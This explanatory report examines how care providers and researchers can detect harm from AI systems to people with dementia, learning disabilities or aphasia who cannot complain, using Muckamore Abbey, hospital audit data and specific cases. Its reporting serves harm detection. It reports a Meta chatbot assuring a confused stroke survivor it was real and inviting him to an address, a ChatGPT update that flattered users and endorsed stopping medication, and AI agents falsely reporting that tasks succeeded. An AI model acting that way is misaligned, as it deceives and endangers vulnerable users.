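# Detecting harm from AI systems when the affected people cannot speak up

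## Who cannot complain, and where they meet AI

People who cannot complain are those who cannot notice, describe or safely report harm to themselves because of their cognition, communication or dependence on others. They include many people with dementia or severe learning disabilities, and some who have had a stroke. Care homes and hospitals have looked after such people for decades and have had to work out how to detect harm that no resident or patient mentions. The same problem now arises with artificial intelligence (AI), which is software that has learned from large amounts of data to hold a conversation, recognise a fall, draft a document or score a risk. Care providers and public authorities have begun to use it with people who cannot object when it goes wrong.

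The usual ways of finding out about harm are reporting channels, which depend on somebody speaking up. A relative fills in a complaint form, a nurse files an incident report (a record that staff make, by choice or because they must, after something goes wrong), or a chatbot user presses the thumbs-down button. If a channel receives no reports, it may mean that nothing happened or that the people affected could not speak up.

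### The people

Dementia, a progressive loss of memory, reasoning and language, makes it harder to complain. In the moderate stage, a person may forget by the afternoon what happened that morning, or place it in the wrong year, so that a listener doubts the whole account. In the severe stage, people may have few words left, and they show distress by shouting, pacing or refusing food.

A severe learning disability (in American usage, an intellectual disability) begins before adulthood. Many people who have one speak little or not at all, and rely on signs, pictures or sounds that only people who know them well can interpret. However, cerebral palsy or motor neurone disease can prevent a person from speaking without impairing their thinking.

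Some stroke survivors have aphasia, a loss of language that may affect speaking, understanding, reading and writing, although they know very well what has happened to them. Others talk fluently but have lost memory or attention, or don't realize that anything is wrong.

Other people could describe the harm but keep quiet because whoever would hear the complaint also helps them wash, eat and use the toilet. Patients with learning disabilities were in that position at Muckamore Abbey, the Northern Irish hospital where abuse led to a public inquiry. One person can have dementia, aphasia and a reason to be afraid at the same time.

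The ability to complain also varies from day to day and from one problem to another. Someone may be able to complain about the cold food in front of them but not about a wrong entry in a file. Members of two working groups, one of people with dementia and one of carers, describe this in a report they wrote with Alzheimer Europe, a federation of dementia charities. One contributor warned that scam calls using AI are most dangerous "if you are having a bad day". Another felt able to make decisions but added, "I realise I might not always be seeing the full picture." According to the report, people in the early stages of dementia may in some situations be more exposed to harm than those in later stages, because they still live independently and may not recognise a risk or have anyone at hand to help.

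The ability to complain does not closely match legal capacity. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 treats capacity as the ability to make a particular decision at the time it arises, which means being able to understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it and communicate a choice. A woman may have the capacity to agree to a fall sensor in her bedroom but be unable to tell, on the night she falls, that the sensor raised no alarm. A man who lacks the capacity to manage his savings may still be able to tell a visitor that the voice from the speaker frightens him. An organisation that uses its capacity assessments as a list of who can complain will include some people who cannot and leave out some who can.

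### Four kinds of contact with AI

Usually one organisation, the developer, builds an AI system for care, and another, the deployer, uses it with people. A care home that buys a fall sensor is a deployer, and so is a council that gives its social workers a transcription tool. What the affected person can notice depends a good deal on which of four kinds of contact they have with the system.

People talk directly to some AI systems. Centre for Care's *AI in care augmentation or depletion* (2025) lists voice assistants that give reminders and advice, and chatbots that help people find services and sort their requests for support. IMPACT's *Exploring the use of artificial intelligence (AI) in adult social care* reports that Hampshire County Council has run a trial with Amazon's Echo speakers. People can also use companion apps, in which a chatbot plays a friend or partner, at home with no care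 provider involved. People who talk to a system at least encounter it, but they may not recognise it as a machine. For example, Thongbue Wongbandue, an American whose mind had been affected by a stroke, died in 2025 after setting out to meet a chatbot that he believed was a woman.

Other systems monitor people. *Using AI in adult social care* (2026), the British Department of Health and Social Care's guidance for care providers, describes sensors that track movement, sound, heart rate and breathing, detect changes in gait, and alert staff when someone seems to be deteriorating. Acoustic monitors pick up disturbances at night, so staff need to make fewer checks that wake residents. The guidance also covers software that scores a person's pain from muscle movements in images of their face and a care worker's record of how they move and what sounds they make. The department considers this software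 particularly useful for people who cannot voice their pain or are reluctant to report it, but they are also the people least able to contradict a score that is too low.

Sensors can monitor people with dementia without their participation. Kadem, Masri and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Ambient and Wearable Sensing for Automated Monitoring in Dementia Care*, reviewed 48 studies, of which 15 used wearable sensors, 18 used ambient sensors (in the room, bed or floor) and 15 used both. Wearables give more precise readings, but people with dementia forget them, take them off or resist them. The reviewers judge ambient sensors better suited to advanced dementia because they require nothing from the person. For the same reason, a resident can live with one for years without knowing it is there.

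Staff also use AI to write about people. Transcription tools turn a social worker's conversation with a client into a note, and language models, which generate text, draft care plans and summarise long files. In *Scribe and prejudice*, written for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, Parker (2026) says AI could let social workers spend considerably more time with people, but warns of serious consequences if nobody reviews the output properly. CARE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mentions one such consequence, erroneous warnings of suicidal thoughts in official records. AI can also get the emphasis wrong. Researchers at the London School of Economics found that Google's Gemma model played down women's physical and mental problems compared with men's when it generated and summarised case notes (*AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care*, LSE, 2025). A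 woman described in such a note is unlikely to read it, and if she did, she would have no note about a man to compare it with.

Finally, AI systems make or shape decisions such as how many hours of care someone receives, whether an insurer pays for treatment, and who counts as high risk. In Australia's Integrated Assessment Tool, one algorithm sets an older person's funding classification and another sets their priority for support at home. Human assessors have no legal power to replace the result, even when they think it is clinically inappropriate. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports the Ombudsman's finding that the department had administered the system unreasonably. The investigation did not test whether the results were clinically correct, so it did not show how many older people had received a wrong one. A review route for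 exceptional circumstances should open in January 2027. There is less public evidence on insurance. *Media Monitor* (2026), a news digest, relays press reports of problems in a pilot that uses AI to authorise or deny some types of care under Medicare, the American public insurance scheme for older and disabled people.

A person may never learn that an AI system monitored them, drafted their notes or set their care hours. They would notice only the result, such as a long wait on the floor after a fall or a shorter visit, and would have no reason to connect it with software. Complaints about the AI must then come from someone who knows it exists, usually the staff who rely on it. *Artificial intelligence in dementia care* (2026), a paper in *Frontiers in Dementia*, says more generally that people with dementia may rely increasingly on others to interpret the output of algorithms and act on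 it.

### How much AI is in use

Nobody has counted the people affected, and the available figures measure different things. The largest survey for England is the Department of Health and Social Care's *Findings from the 2025 adult social care provider technology survey* (2026), which 1,085 providers answered in February and March 2025. Sixty per cent of them provided dementia care and 44% supported people with learning disabilities. Forty-three per cent used monitoring equipment with sensors, rising from 20% of the smallest providers to 57% of the largest, and 14% used audio assistants such as smart speakers. These figures cover technology in general rather than AI specifically, so a simple movement alarm may be in the same category as a system that predicts falls. Participation was voluntary, and the department warns against using the results to plan for the whole sector.

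Councils have quickly adopted AI writing tools. CARE, citing the Ada Lovelace Institute, reports that 85 local authorities use AI transcription in social care, and LSE reported in August 2025 that over half of England's councils were using language models to support social workers. The notes go into care records that four in five English care providers now keep digitally, and these digital records cover almost 90% of people who draw on care, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026). The same announcement describes a pilot in Swindon in which an AI tool cut the average assessment conversation from 90 minutes to 30. The department presents this as time saved. It could also leave a person with aphasia, who may need a minute to find one word, with an hour less to make themselves understood. The announcement does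 not report what was missed in the shorter conversations.

In October 2026 the Institute for Ethics in AI at the University of Oxford and three partner organisations published a report on how care leaders use AI. *Care leaders lack regulatory clarity around AI governance, research finds* (Lepone, 2026) reports that most of the 26 leaders who answered the survey use AI daily and feel somewhat or very confident with it, despite little formal training. The leaders named unclear governance requirements as their greatest difficulty, and many had written their own policies. A survey of 26 people can show what kinds of use exist but not how common they are. A fuller report, with findings from 20 interviews, is due before the end of the year, according to Dementia Community's *Report documenting care leaders' experiences of using AI published*. The government guidance of September 2026, by contrast,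 states that many providers have yet to introduce any AI. Both may be right, since a manager may use a chatbot every day to draft policies but run a home with no AI in its bedrooms.

American figures cover an even broader category, health care and social assistance, which includes dentists and nurseries as well as nursing homes. In the Census Bureau survey for 21 September to 4 October 2026, 27.6% of businesses in that category used AI, compared with 24.6% of all businesses, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

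Evaluation of AI seems to lag behind its use. In a survey of specialist and supported housing, Housing LIN's *AI State of the Nation Report* (2026) found that eight of 33 respondents had evaluated their use of AI and five of 40 had involved residents in decisions about it. The numbers are small, but the sector houses many of the people described above. Contributors to SCIE's *Emerging AI Issues and Trends in Adult Social Care Insights Report* (2026) raised concerns including consent, capacity and accuracy.

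### What counts as harm

Health services use the term adverse event for harm that comes from care, or the lack of it, rather than from the person's illness. The definition also applies to AI. A chatbot can cause harm by advising someone to stop taking their tablets. A system can also cause harm by what it fails to produce, as when an alarm does not sound, a summary leaves out a need, or a pain score stays too low. Harm by omission is especially important here because it leaves so little evidence. Someone can check a false sentence in a care note, but if a sensor misses a fall, its log may look the same as on a night when nobody fell.

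Calling something an omission requires saying what should have happened. Suppose night staff used to look into each bedroom every two hours, and the home replaces these rounds with acoustic monitoring. A resident falls just after one o'clock, the system raises no alarm, and staff find him at seven. The system failed at the job the home bought it for, and it left him worse off, because the two o'clock round would have found him. If the home had never made night rounds, the system would still have failed, but it would not have left him worse off, because he would have lain there until seven anyway. Harm monitoring should record both cases. The comparison with life before the system is still worth making separately, because it bears on whether the home should keep the system.

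An AI tool can make an error without harming anyone. For example, a social worker may delete a false warning of suicidal thoughts before anyone acts on it. Such errors are worth counting, since the next one may not be caught, but they should be recorded separately from harms.

### Finding harm without a complaint

Care services have developed four main ways of finding harm that nobody reports, and most of the evidence for them comes from human care:

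- Proxy indicators are measurable signs that tend to accompany harm, such as unexplained bruises, weight loss or a rise in sedative use.
- Proxy reporters are relatives, friends, care workers or advocates who report on another person's behalf.
- Audits take a sample of records and look for harm whether or not anyone complained, often with a trigger tool (a fixed list of clues that tells reviewers which cases to read closely); the equivalent for AI is a log audit, a review of stored conversations, alerts or decisions.
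- Unannounced observation means watching care, or a system at work, without warning those who run it, and with AI it can include a simulated user, an actor or language model that plays a person with a given impairment.

Two numbers describe how well any of these methods works. Sensitivity is the share of real harms that a method finds. Positive predictive value is the share of its alarms that are real harms. For example, suppose 20 of 200 residents came to harm last month and a method flagged 30 residents, 12 of them correctly. Its sensitivity is 12 out of 20, or 60%, and its positive predictive value is 12 out of 30, or 40%. The method missed eight harmed residents, and staff looked into 18 cases where the resident had not been harmed.

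Positive predictive value depends heavily on how common harm is. In the example, the method wrongly flagged 18 of the 180 unharmed residents, or one in ten. If only two of the 200 residents had been harmed, the same method would on average flag about 20 unharmed residents and one harmed one, and its positive predictive value would drop to roughly 6%. Sensitivity is hard to calculate because someone must know about all 20 harms, including the eight that the method missed.

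## Why harm goes unreported

Before a reporting channel can pick up a harm, several people have to do several things, and any of them can go wrong. Take the resident who falls at night and lies on the floor for six hours because his acoustic monitor raised no alarm. Those six hours will count as harm from the monitor only if:

- somebody notices how long he lay there, which he may not remember and the night staff did not see;
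- somebody regards the wait as harm, and as something the monitor should have prevented, rather than as one more fall by a frail man;
- that person can say so, in speech or on a form;
- they dare to, although the resident will need the same staff to wash him tomorrow and a care worker may not want to get a colleague into trouble;
- whoever hears the account believes it;
- somebody records it where others can compare it with similar cases, because a line in the man's own file will not reveal that the same monitor failed in three other homes.

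Losses at these steps multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that somebody notices 60% of harms, people recognise half of those as harm, they report half of what they recognise, and managers record 80% of the reports where someone can count them. The channel's sensitivity, the share of harms that reaches the figures, is then 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 12%. "Report" here covers both being able to speak and daring to, and "record" includes being believed.

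Better record-keeping alone would help little. If managers recorded every report, the share of harms counted would rise from 12% to 15%. If people also reported every harm they recognised, the share would reach only 30%, because nobody recognised the other 70%. For a person with severe dementia and no visitors, the share of harms that anyone notices may be close to zero, in which case the share counted will be too, even with a good complaint form.

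Having a second person who might report a harm helps, but less than one would hope. If a resident and his daughter each had an independent 12% chance of getting a harm counted, the chance that at least one of them succeeded would be 1 − 0.88², or about 23%. But the daughter often relies on staff to tell her what happened, so one care worker's silence can prevent both of them from getting the harm counted.

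Underreporting also distorts comparisons. Two wings of a care home might each have 50 harms in a year. The home might count 20 of them (40%) on the wing where most residents can talk, but only two (4%) on the wing where few can. The manager may well inspect the first wing and overlook the second. A rising count is also ambiguous, since it can mean more harm or better reporting.

### Muckamore Abbey Hospital

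Managers responsible for Muckamore Abbey Hospital in Northern Ireland accepted a reassuring explanation for a rising count. The hospital cared for people with learning disabilities and autistic people, and the Belfast Health and Social Care Trust, a public body, has managed it since 2007. A public inquiry led by the barrister Tom Kark covered the years 1999 to 2021 and reported in June 2026. The panel heard 235 witnesses, over 90 of them relatives of patients, and found that staff had abused and systematically bullied patients, according to a summary by Patient Safety Learning (2026).

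Few of the patients at Muckamore Abbey Hospital could have made a complaint. In the Muckamore Abbey Hospital Inquiry's *Chair's Address Introducing the Report* (2026), Kark said that almost all of them had severe learning disabilities or were autistic, and that the great majority were non-verbal. Some patients managed to say that staff had assaulted them, but the panel had very little direct evidence of this kind. Patients also sometimes kept quiet because they were afraid.

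The Muckamore Abbey Hospital Inquiry's *Easy Read Version of Executive Summary* (2026) lists what patients' families noticed: unexplained cuts, bruises and broken bones, dirty clothes, large changes in weight, the loss of everyday skills, and fear of going back to the hospital after a visit home. Some relatives described heavily medicated patients as "zombified". Many families learned of an injury only when they visited, or after a long delay.

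Staff usually said that the patient had hurt himself, had been hit by another patient, was clumsy, or had fallen in the night. Kark accepted that some injuries did happen in these ways, which made it hard to refute any single explanation. Families stopped believing these explanations when injuries appeared on parts of the body that a person can hardly injure alone, when similar marks kept coming back, or when a patient got hurt while supposedly under constant supervision. Similar bruises on the upper arms of several patients would be much stronger evidence than one bruise on a man who often bangs into furniture, but somebody would have to compare them.

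Relatives who considered complaining feared that staff would retaliate against the patient. Witnesses described warnings, open or implied, that a complaint could affect care or future admissions. Complaints often led to no clear result, partly because the patient could not give evidence and investigators had little other evidence. Claire McKeegan, a solicitor for several families, said that for years people had dismissed the families as exaggerating (Irish Examiner's *'Profound and deeply troubling' failures in care of vulnerable people at hospital*). Catherine Fox complained repeatedly that staff were shutting her daughter Alicia alone in a very small room for hours, with no bathroom and a broken call buzzer. She took her complaint as far as a health minister, who replied that it was a matter for the trust, according to the BBC's *'My disabled son was punched'*. Many staff also kept quiet.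 The Irish News (2018) reported that a trust director had told relatives there was no explanation for the "culture of silence" at the hospital.

When somebody did accept a complaint, the ward often dealt with it itself, so the trust had no reliable count of complaints. The trust also merged incident reports, complaints and safeguarding referrals (official alerts that someone may be at risk of abuse) into totals for all its services, which hid the pattern at one hospital.

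From 2011 onwards, violence between patients and the use of seclusion both rose. The trust's accepted explanation for the violence was that reporting systems had improved. Better reporting can raise the number of recorded incidents, but it should mostly add minor ones that staff used to ignore, so a parallel rise in injuries that needed a doctor would have counted against this explanation. Kark's criticism is that nobody put together and assessed the data the trust already held. A 2012 investigation into staff conduct on one ward, Ennis, might have prompted wider questions, but it concentrated on individual liability and on that ward.

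Outside inspectors also missed the abuse. The Regulation and Quality Improvement Authority (RQIA), Northern Ireland's care regulator, inspected Muckamore more than 100 times between 2009 and 2019 and found staff shortages, weak safeguarding and too much restraint and seclusion. Its inspectors relied heavily on documents, had limited contact with patients and families, and acknowledged that staff behaved differently once inspectors arrived on a ward. They had the legal power to view the hospital's CCTV but did not do so, even after the trust and the police had watched the footage. RQIA's *Muckamore Abbey Hospital Inquiry Report* (2026), a statement issued on the day of publication, acknowledges "significant shortcomings" in care and oversight and promises reform.

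The abuse came to light in 2017 through one father's persistence and video recorded by accident. Glynn Brown learned that staff might have assaulted his son Aaron, who does not speak. He asked for the video and was told there was none, because nobody had switched on the cameras the hospital had installed six months earlier. They had been running the whole time. The BBC reports that police later found 300,000 hours of footage and, after an early review, said they had identified 1,500 crimes on a single ward. By June 2026 they had reported 124 people to prosecutors, according to the Police Service of Northern Ireland's *Statement following Muckamore Public Inquiry* (2026).

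The cameras recorded the abuse for six months before anyone found out, because nobody watched the footage until someone reported a problem. Harm recorded in an AI system's stored conversations and alerts likewise goes unnoticed until somebody reads them. Reviewing records properly also takes work. The trust's first reviewers watched samples from eight cameras at up to eight times normal speed, and one of them called the task "impossible". The panel did not try to establish how much abuse each patient had suffered, so nobody knows what share of it the complaints captured.

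### What hospitals leave out of their records

Staff who hit patients at Muckamore had every reason to hide it, unlike the people involved in most AI failures. A sensor, for example, can miss a fall without anybody wanting to cover it up. But a large American study suggests that harm is not usually recorded even when nobody is trying to hide it.

In July 2025 the Office of Inspector General (OIG), the watchdog of the US Department of Health and Human Services, published *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*. OIG investigators first identified harms in a sample of 770 Medicare patients discharged in October 2018, then asked the hospitals whether each harm had appeared in their incident reports or any other surveillance system. This design avoids the usual difficulty in measuring sensitivity, the share of harms a system detects, because the investigators knew about harms that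 the hospitals might have missed.

The replies, from 154 hospitals, covered 266 harms. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that the hospitals failed to capture 49% of these harms, and that investigators could not tell whether they had captured another 16%. The hospitals had certainly captured the other 94, so the combined sensitivity of their systems was between 35% and 51%. Severe harms were no more likely to be captured than temporary ones, which is evidence against the common assumption that serious harms will come to light on their own.

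For 46% of the missed harms, staff did not consider the event to be harm. For another 18%, recording such events was not standard practice at the hospital. The investigators often traced both reasons to narrow definitions of harm. A care home could make the same mistake with AI by counting only injuries as incidents, which would exclude an AI-written summary that left out a resident's need for help with eating.

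Hospitals found most of the harms they did capture by actively looking for them. Reviews of medical records flagged 54% of these harms, and real-time monitoring of patients flagged 40%. A hospital that relied only on staff incident reports would presumably have found far fewer. Reviewers who search records with a trigger tool find many harms that have no incident report.

Even captured harms seldom led to changes. The study had follow-up information on 48 of the 94 captured harms. Hospitals had investigated 17 of these, and 11 of those investigations led to improvements such as staff training or closer monitoring. If the 48 were typical, about 8% of all the harms in the study led to a change (94/266 × 11/48). Hospitals that did not investigate often explained that the harm was not preventable, that they already knew the cause and had dealt with it, or that it was a known complication. Someone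 who expects a transcription tool to make mistakes could easily decide not to investigate the next one for the same reason.

The sample consisted of Medicare patients in general, many of whom could speak for themselves, so it does not give a figure for people who cannot complain. Evidence from nursing homes is closer to their situation. The National Institute of Justice's *Extent of Elder Abuse Victimization* (2009) describes a study of mistreatment of residents by other residents in ten homes with 1,846 residents. For the same two-week period, researchers asked staff and residents about incidents, observed the homes, and read charts and incident reports. Direct-care staff reported an average of 4.3 incidents, but the homes' accident and incident reports contained none.

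The staff in that study had noticed the incidents and could describe them when a researcher asked, but they had not filed reports. Residents were the second most accurate source, ahead of the paperwork, so it would be wrong to dismiss people in nursing homes as witnesses. The study covers only one kind of harm, which staff may regard as part of the job, but falls also go unreported, even though they are a far more familiar safety problem.

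### Elder abuse figures

Arguments about under-reporting often cite figures for abuse of older people, but these need care because estimates differ widely. The National Center on Elder Abuse, an American resource centre, states that nearly 24 incidents go undetected for every one reported to authorities, citing a 2020 literature review by Storey. The centre's research brief *Elder Mistreatment in Long-Term Care* gives a much lower ratio for nursing homes and similar settings, with five hidden cases for each reported one. Authorities would learn of about 4% of cases on the higher ratio and about 17% on the lower.

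The higher figure goes back to a study in New York State, which compared what older people told interviewers with the cases that agencies had on file. People too impaired to be interviewed were left out unless a relative or carer answered for them, and a carer who is responsible for the abuse is unlikely to mention it. If the people left out suffer abuse that agencies don't know about, that abuse is missing from both counts, and the true ratio is higher than 24. The figure is therefore good evidence that reporting fails even among people who can talk, but a poor guide to how badly it fails for everyone else.

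Surveys in institutions have the same problem. Yon and colleagues pooled studies from several countries in a 2019 meta-analysis. About two in three staff admitted to having abused a resident in the previous year. Residents' own accounts yielded estimates for particular kinds of abuse, such as 33.4% for psychological abuse, 14.1% for physical abuse and 11.6% for neglect, but too few studies had collected these accounts to estimate an overall rate.

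The staff figure counts workers who admitted at least one act of abuse, so it does not mean that two in three residents suffered abuse. One worker may have mistreated many residents or snapped at one person once. The figure indicates that the people best placed to know about mistreatment will admit to it in a confidential survey, though presumably few of them had reported themselves. Residents with severe dementia are the least likely to appear in the surveys of residents. The National Center on Elder Abuse lists the usual reasons victims say nothing, including fear of retaliation, embarrassment, dependence on the abuser, and physical or cognitive impairment that leaves them unable to report.

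### Reporting channels for AI

To report harm from AI, a person must also know that an AI system was involved, which they may never learn. The other steps are the same, and we can examine what each existing channel and proposal requires of the person harmed.

The simplest way to report harm is the thumbs-down button under a chatbot's answer. It works if users read the answer, realise that something is wrong with it, understand what the button does and bother to press it. A person with dementia may follow bad advice about their medication because it sounded kind, and users in general rate some harmful conversations highly. People whom an AI system monitors in bed, describes in a case file or scores for risk have no button to press.

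In *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing*, Cha (2026) argues that current systems give users few ways to report harm or dispute what the system has inferred about them. Cha adds that auditors usually test a model without memory of earlier conversations, so they miss harm that develops over weeks as the model adapts to one person. Cha proposes letting users and their communities describe harm as it happens.

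Both criticisms apply fully to people who cannot complain, but the remedy does not. Cha acknowledges that the paper is restricted to "experiential harms", which users can identify and report themselves. Cha argues that harm depends on how a person interprets an answer, which makes sense for harms of this kind. But if a pain score is too low and a resident goes without a painkiller as a result, he is harmed however he interprets the score. Cha also warns that teaching a system what hurts you takes effort and means giving up privacy, and that this burden falls most heavily on minorities. Someone with aphasia would need even more effort for every sentence.

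Even articulate users can find that they have nowhere to take a complaint. *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (Eom, Renner and Chinn, 2026) reports interviews with 20 people who had used AI companions for between four months and five years. Some had received sexual content they had not asked for, and others described growing emotional dependence. They coped by limiting their use, dealing with the stigma and resigning themselves to the loss of privacy, and they found no meaningful recourse to the companies. The researchers recruited on Reddit and acknowledge that this produced a reflective and articulate sample. As they say, such a sample suits a study of how committed users understand their own experience, but the interviews probably understate how hard it is to complain for a user who has had a stroke and believes that the companion is a real woman.

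Researchers can also collect complaints that people make elsewhere. For *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues had a language model search 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 and found 575,000 that described harm from AI or worry about it. They sorted these into 12 categories and 47 subcategories without starting from an expert list. User frustration was the largest category, with 45% of the posts, while 14% concerned psychological distress. Some of the harms, such as grief when a company discontinues an AI companion, were missing from the expert classification they used for comparison.

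The method requires the person harmed to notice the problem, connect it with AI and write about it in public. The researchers also dropped posts of fewer than 50 words to reduce noise. This is reasonable, but it also excludes people who can write only a little. They acknowledge that Reddit has too many young, male, American and highly educated users to represent the public, call the posts "partial, distributed and noisy traces", and suggest applying the same method to other sources. They also note that users may be unable to detect a failure when an AI agent confidently tells them that a task has succeeded.

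The study's accuracy check shows how easily readers can confuse a model's sensitivity in a small sample with its sensitivity across all posts. Two researchers read 50 posts that the model had accepted and 50 that it had rejected. The model had found 97% of the posts about harm in this sample, which implies that only one of the 50 rejected posts was about harm. But the model had rejected more than five million posts in total, and the same error rate among them would mean roughly 100,000 missed posts and a sensitivity nearer 80%. One post is weak evidence for either figure. Both figures measure only the share of posts about harm that the model found, so they leave out harms that nobody posted about.

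Incident databases draw mainly on the news. Rowe and colleagues describe two of the best known. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a monitor that uses language models to catalogue incidents from news outlets around the world, and has more than 17,000. The AI Incident Database has over 1,600 reports, which people submit from news, industry and academic sources. A harm reaches either database through the press only if a journalist learns of it and it is striking enough to publish. The death of Thongbue Wongbandue, who had set out to meet a chatbot, was striking enough. Newspapers will probably never report on a resident who eats less because a summary omitted her swallowing problem, or on the 40 others whose summaries contain the same omission.

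*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) proposes a reporting channel intended to avoid several of these weaknesses. People would report individual experiences with a specific AI system to an administrator, who would combine the reports over time and act when a pattern emerged. The administrator could be the developer, an organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital, or an outside body. The proposal is based on the American system for reporting vaccine side effects, in which analysts look for problems that occur more often than expected. Combining reports would have helped at Muckamore, where the trust handled each complaint separately.

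The proposal partly grew out of an episode in April 2025, when OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT and it began to flatter users and endorse dangerous ideas, including stopping medication. So many people posted examples that the company withdrew the update within about a week. Dai and colleagues consider this case lucky because the fault affected nearly everyone and made for funny or alarming posts. Reports of a less dramatic fault that affects a small group might never spread, so they wanted a reporting channel that did not depend on posts becoming popular.

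Their scheme also need not rely on reports from the person harmed. They include users' "loved ones" among the people who might report, and one of their sample reports comes from somebody whose partner has been called a "chosen one" by a chatbot. A care home could in principle invite relatives and care workers to report on a resident's behalf. But it matters a great deal who the reporters are. In the researchers' example of a transcription tool in a hospital, the reports come from the clinicians who use it. Clinicians can correct the errors they notice, but a patient may know that the transcript is wrong and have no way to tell anyone.

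Dai and colleagues discuss several weaknesses of their approach. People may not know that they can report, or may find it too much trouble. Some may submit false reports to manipulate the result, and a developer may ignore the reports it receives. Dai and colleagues see these problems as reasons to design reporting schemes carefully and study them in use. They say the schemes should complement other kinds of evaluation rather than replace them. They knew of no public scheme for AI in mainstream use that met their definition, so there is little experience to judge by.

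They also point to statistical methods that correct for groups who report less often than others. For example, if one harmed person in ten reports, six reports suggest about 60 harms. One of these methods, from their own earlier work, requires an assumption about how far reporting rates can differ between groups. This may be reasonable for applicants to a bank, who can all fill in a form. But if nobody in a group can report and nobody reports for them, there is no number to scale up, and the corrected estimate will be zero even if the system has harmed 60 of them.

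## Listing the harms to look for in a given AI system

An organisation that looks for harm itself, instead of waiting for complaints, has to list the possible harms beforehand, because no complainant will tell it what went wrong. Without a list, it will count the harms its paperwork already covers, such as falls and medication errors, and overlook any that only the new software could cause.

It is best to take one AI system at a time. For each way the system could fail, somebody writes down:

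- who is affected, and which of them could not complain;
- what the failure would do to them;
- who else could see it, by role, and whether that person would connect it with the system;
- how long it could stay hidden if nobody made a special check.

The answers differ a good deal between systems that talk to people, make decisions about them, write about them or monitor them.

### Talking: the death of Thongbue Wongbandue

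Thongbue Wongbandue was 76 and lived with his wife, Linda, in Piscataway, New Jersey. A stroke in 2017 had ended his work as a chef. By early 2025 he was having bouts of confusion and had got lost in his own neighbourhood. Linda booked a dementia screening, but the first appointment was three months away. *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025) reconstructs what happened next from the family's accounts and the full transcript of his chats.

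On the morning of 25 March, Linda found him packing to visit a friend in New York, a city where he no longer knew anyone. He brushed off her questions about who the friend was, and she suspected someone was luring him there to rob him. Their daughter Julie tried to talk him out of it by phone but failed. Linda took him on an errand and then hid his phone, and their son called the police. The police told Linda they could not stop him, but they persuaded him to carry a tracking tag. He set off for the station at 8.45 pm, fell near a car park about two miles away and injured his head and neck. He died on 28 March.

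The family looked through his phone the day after the fall. His calls and texts did not show who the friend was, but in Facebook Messenger they found "Big sis Billie", a chatbot persona that Meta itself had created. Linda did not understand what she was looking at until Julie told her it was an AI.

The conversation is about a thousand words long. In garbled messages, Wongbandue told the chatbot that he had had a stroke and was confused. He asked several times whether it was real, and it assured him that it was, then gave him a street address and a door code. A notice at the top of the chat warned that AI generated the messages, but the chatbot's first few texts pushed it off the screen. The letters "AI" stayed in small type under the persona's name, near a blue tick that Meta uses to mark a profile as authentic.

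Meta declined to comment on the death or to explain why its chatbots may claim to be real people. It said only that Big sis Billie was not, and did not claim to be, Kendall Jenner, the celebrity whose likeness an earlier version had used. After Horwitz asked about Meta's internal rules for chatbots, the company removed passages that allowed romantic role play with children and said it was revising the document. It kept the provisions that allowed false information and romantic role play with adults. Four months after the death, the persona was still proposing dates to a Reuters reporter. Its Instagram profile later went offline, according to The Decoder's *Meta's human-like chatbot personas can mislead users and result in real-world harm*. In Tech Policy Press' *Experts React to Reuters Reports on Meta's AI Chatbot Policies* (2025), Robert Mahari of Stanford University worried that lawmakers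 would focus on age checks for children and neglect vulnerable adults.

The transcript shows what the chatbot wrote, and the death certificate lists the cause of death as blunt force injuries of the neck. The causal link between the invitation and the death is a strong inference. He might have fallen on any walk in the dark, but he had no other known reason to be hurrying to a station that evening.

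Linda noticed her husband's packing and the unknown friend within hours, and she drew a sensible but wrong conclusion. Families are often the first to discover harm, but she had no reason to think of a chatbot. Meta, whose system had produced the messages, did not see him pack. If he had come home unhurt, the family might never have opened Messenger. The entry for a companion chatbot should therefore name two observers, a person at home who sees the preparations and a developer that holds the messages, and record that each has only part of the evidence, so the harm could stay hidden until someone opens the app.

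### Deciding: nH Predict

People who lose a service usually get a letter about it, so this harm is easier to notice than harm in a private chat. It is harder to find out how much a computer shaped the decision. UnitedHealth, an American insurer, has been in court over that question since 2023.

UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth developed nH Predict, a tool that estimates how much care a patient will need after leaving hospital. In the *Plaintiffs' Class Action Complaint* (2023), the estates of Gene Lokken and Dale Tetzloff allege that UnitedHealth used the tool in place of medical professionals to deny care to members of its Medicare Advantage plans, which are private insurance plans within Medicare. Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg in May 2022, according to ThinkAdvisor's *UnitedHealth Faces Suit Over AI-Based Medicare Advantage Claim Denials* (2023). According to a news summary of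 the case, *UnitedHealth Group's 'Flawed' AI Model Wrongfully Denies Elderly Patients Post-Acute Care Coverage*, members can typically have up to 100 days in a nursing home after three days in hospital, but the plaintiffs allege that payment tended to stop after about 14 days.

UnitedHealth rejects this. A spokesperson for its subsidiary Optum told Becker's, in *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, that the company does not use nH Predict to make coverage decisions. The spokesperson said the tool helps staff tell families and care providers what help a patient may need, that decisions follow federal criteria and the terms of the plan, and that the lawsuit "has no merit". Both sides accept that staff consult the tool, and UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) has a section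 on its use by care coordinators. They disagree about how much its estimate influences the outcome. A tool that a company calls a guide can still determine decisions if staff rarely depart from it. Comparing the predicted dates with the dates on which payment stopped would show how often they do.

The plaintiffs' most quoted allegations are that patients who appeal get more than 90% of denials reversed, and that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. Suppose both figures are right and the insurer issues 100,000 denials. Patients would appeal 200 and win 180. The other 99,800 would remain untested, so anywhere from 180 to 99,980 of the denials could be wrong. People probably appeal more often when they have a good case, so the 90% reversal rate may not hold for the denials nobody appealed.

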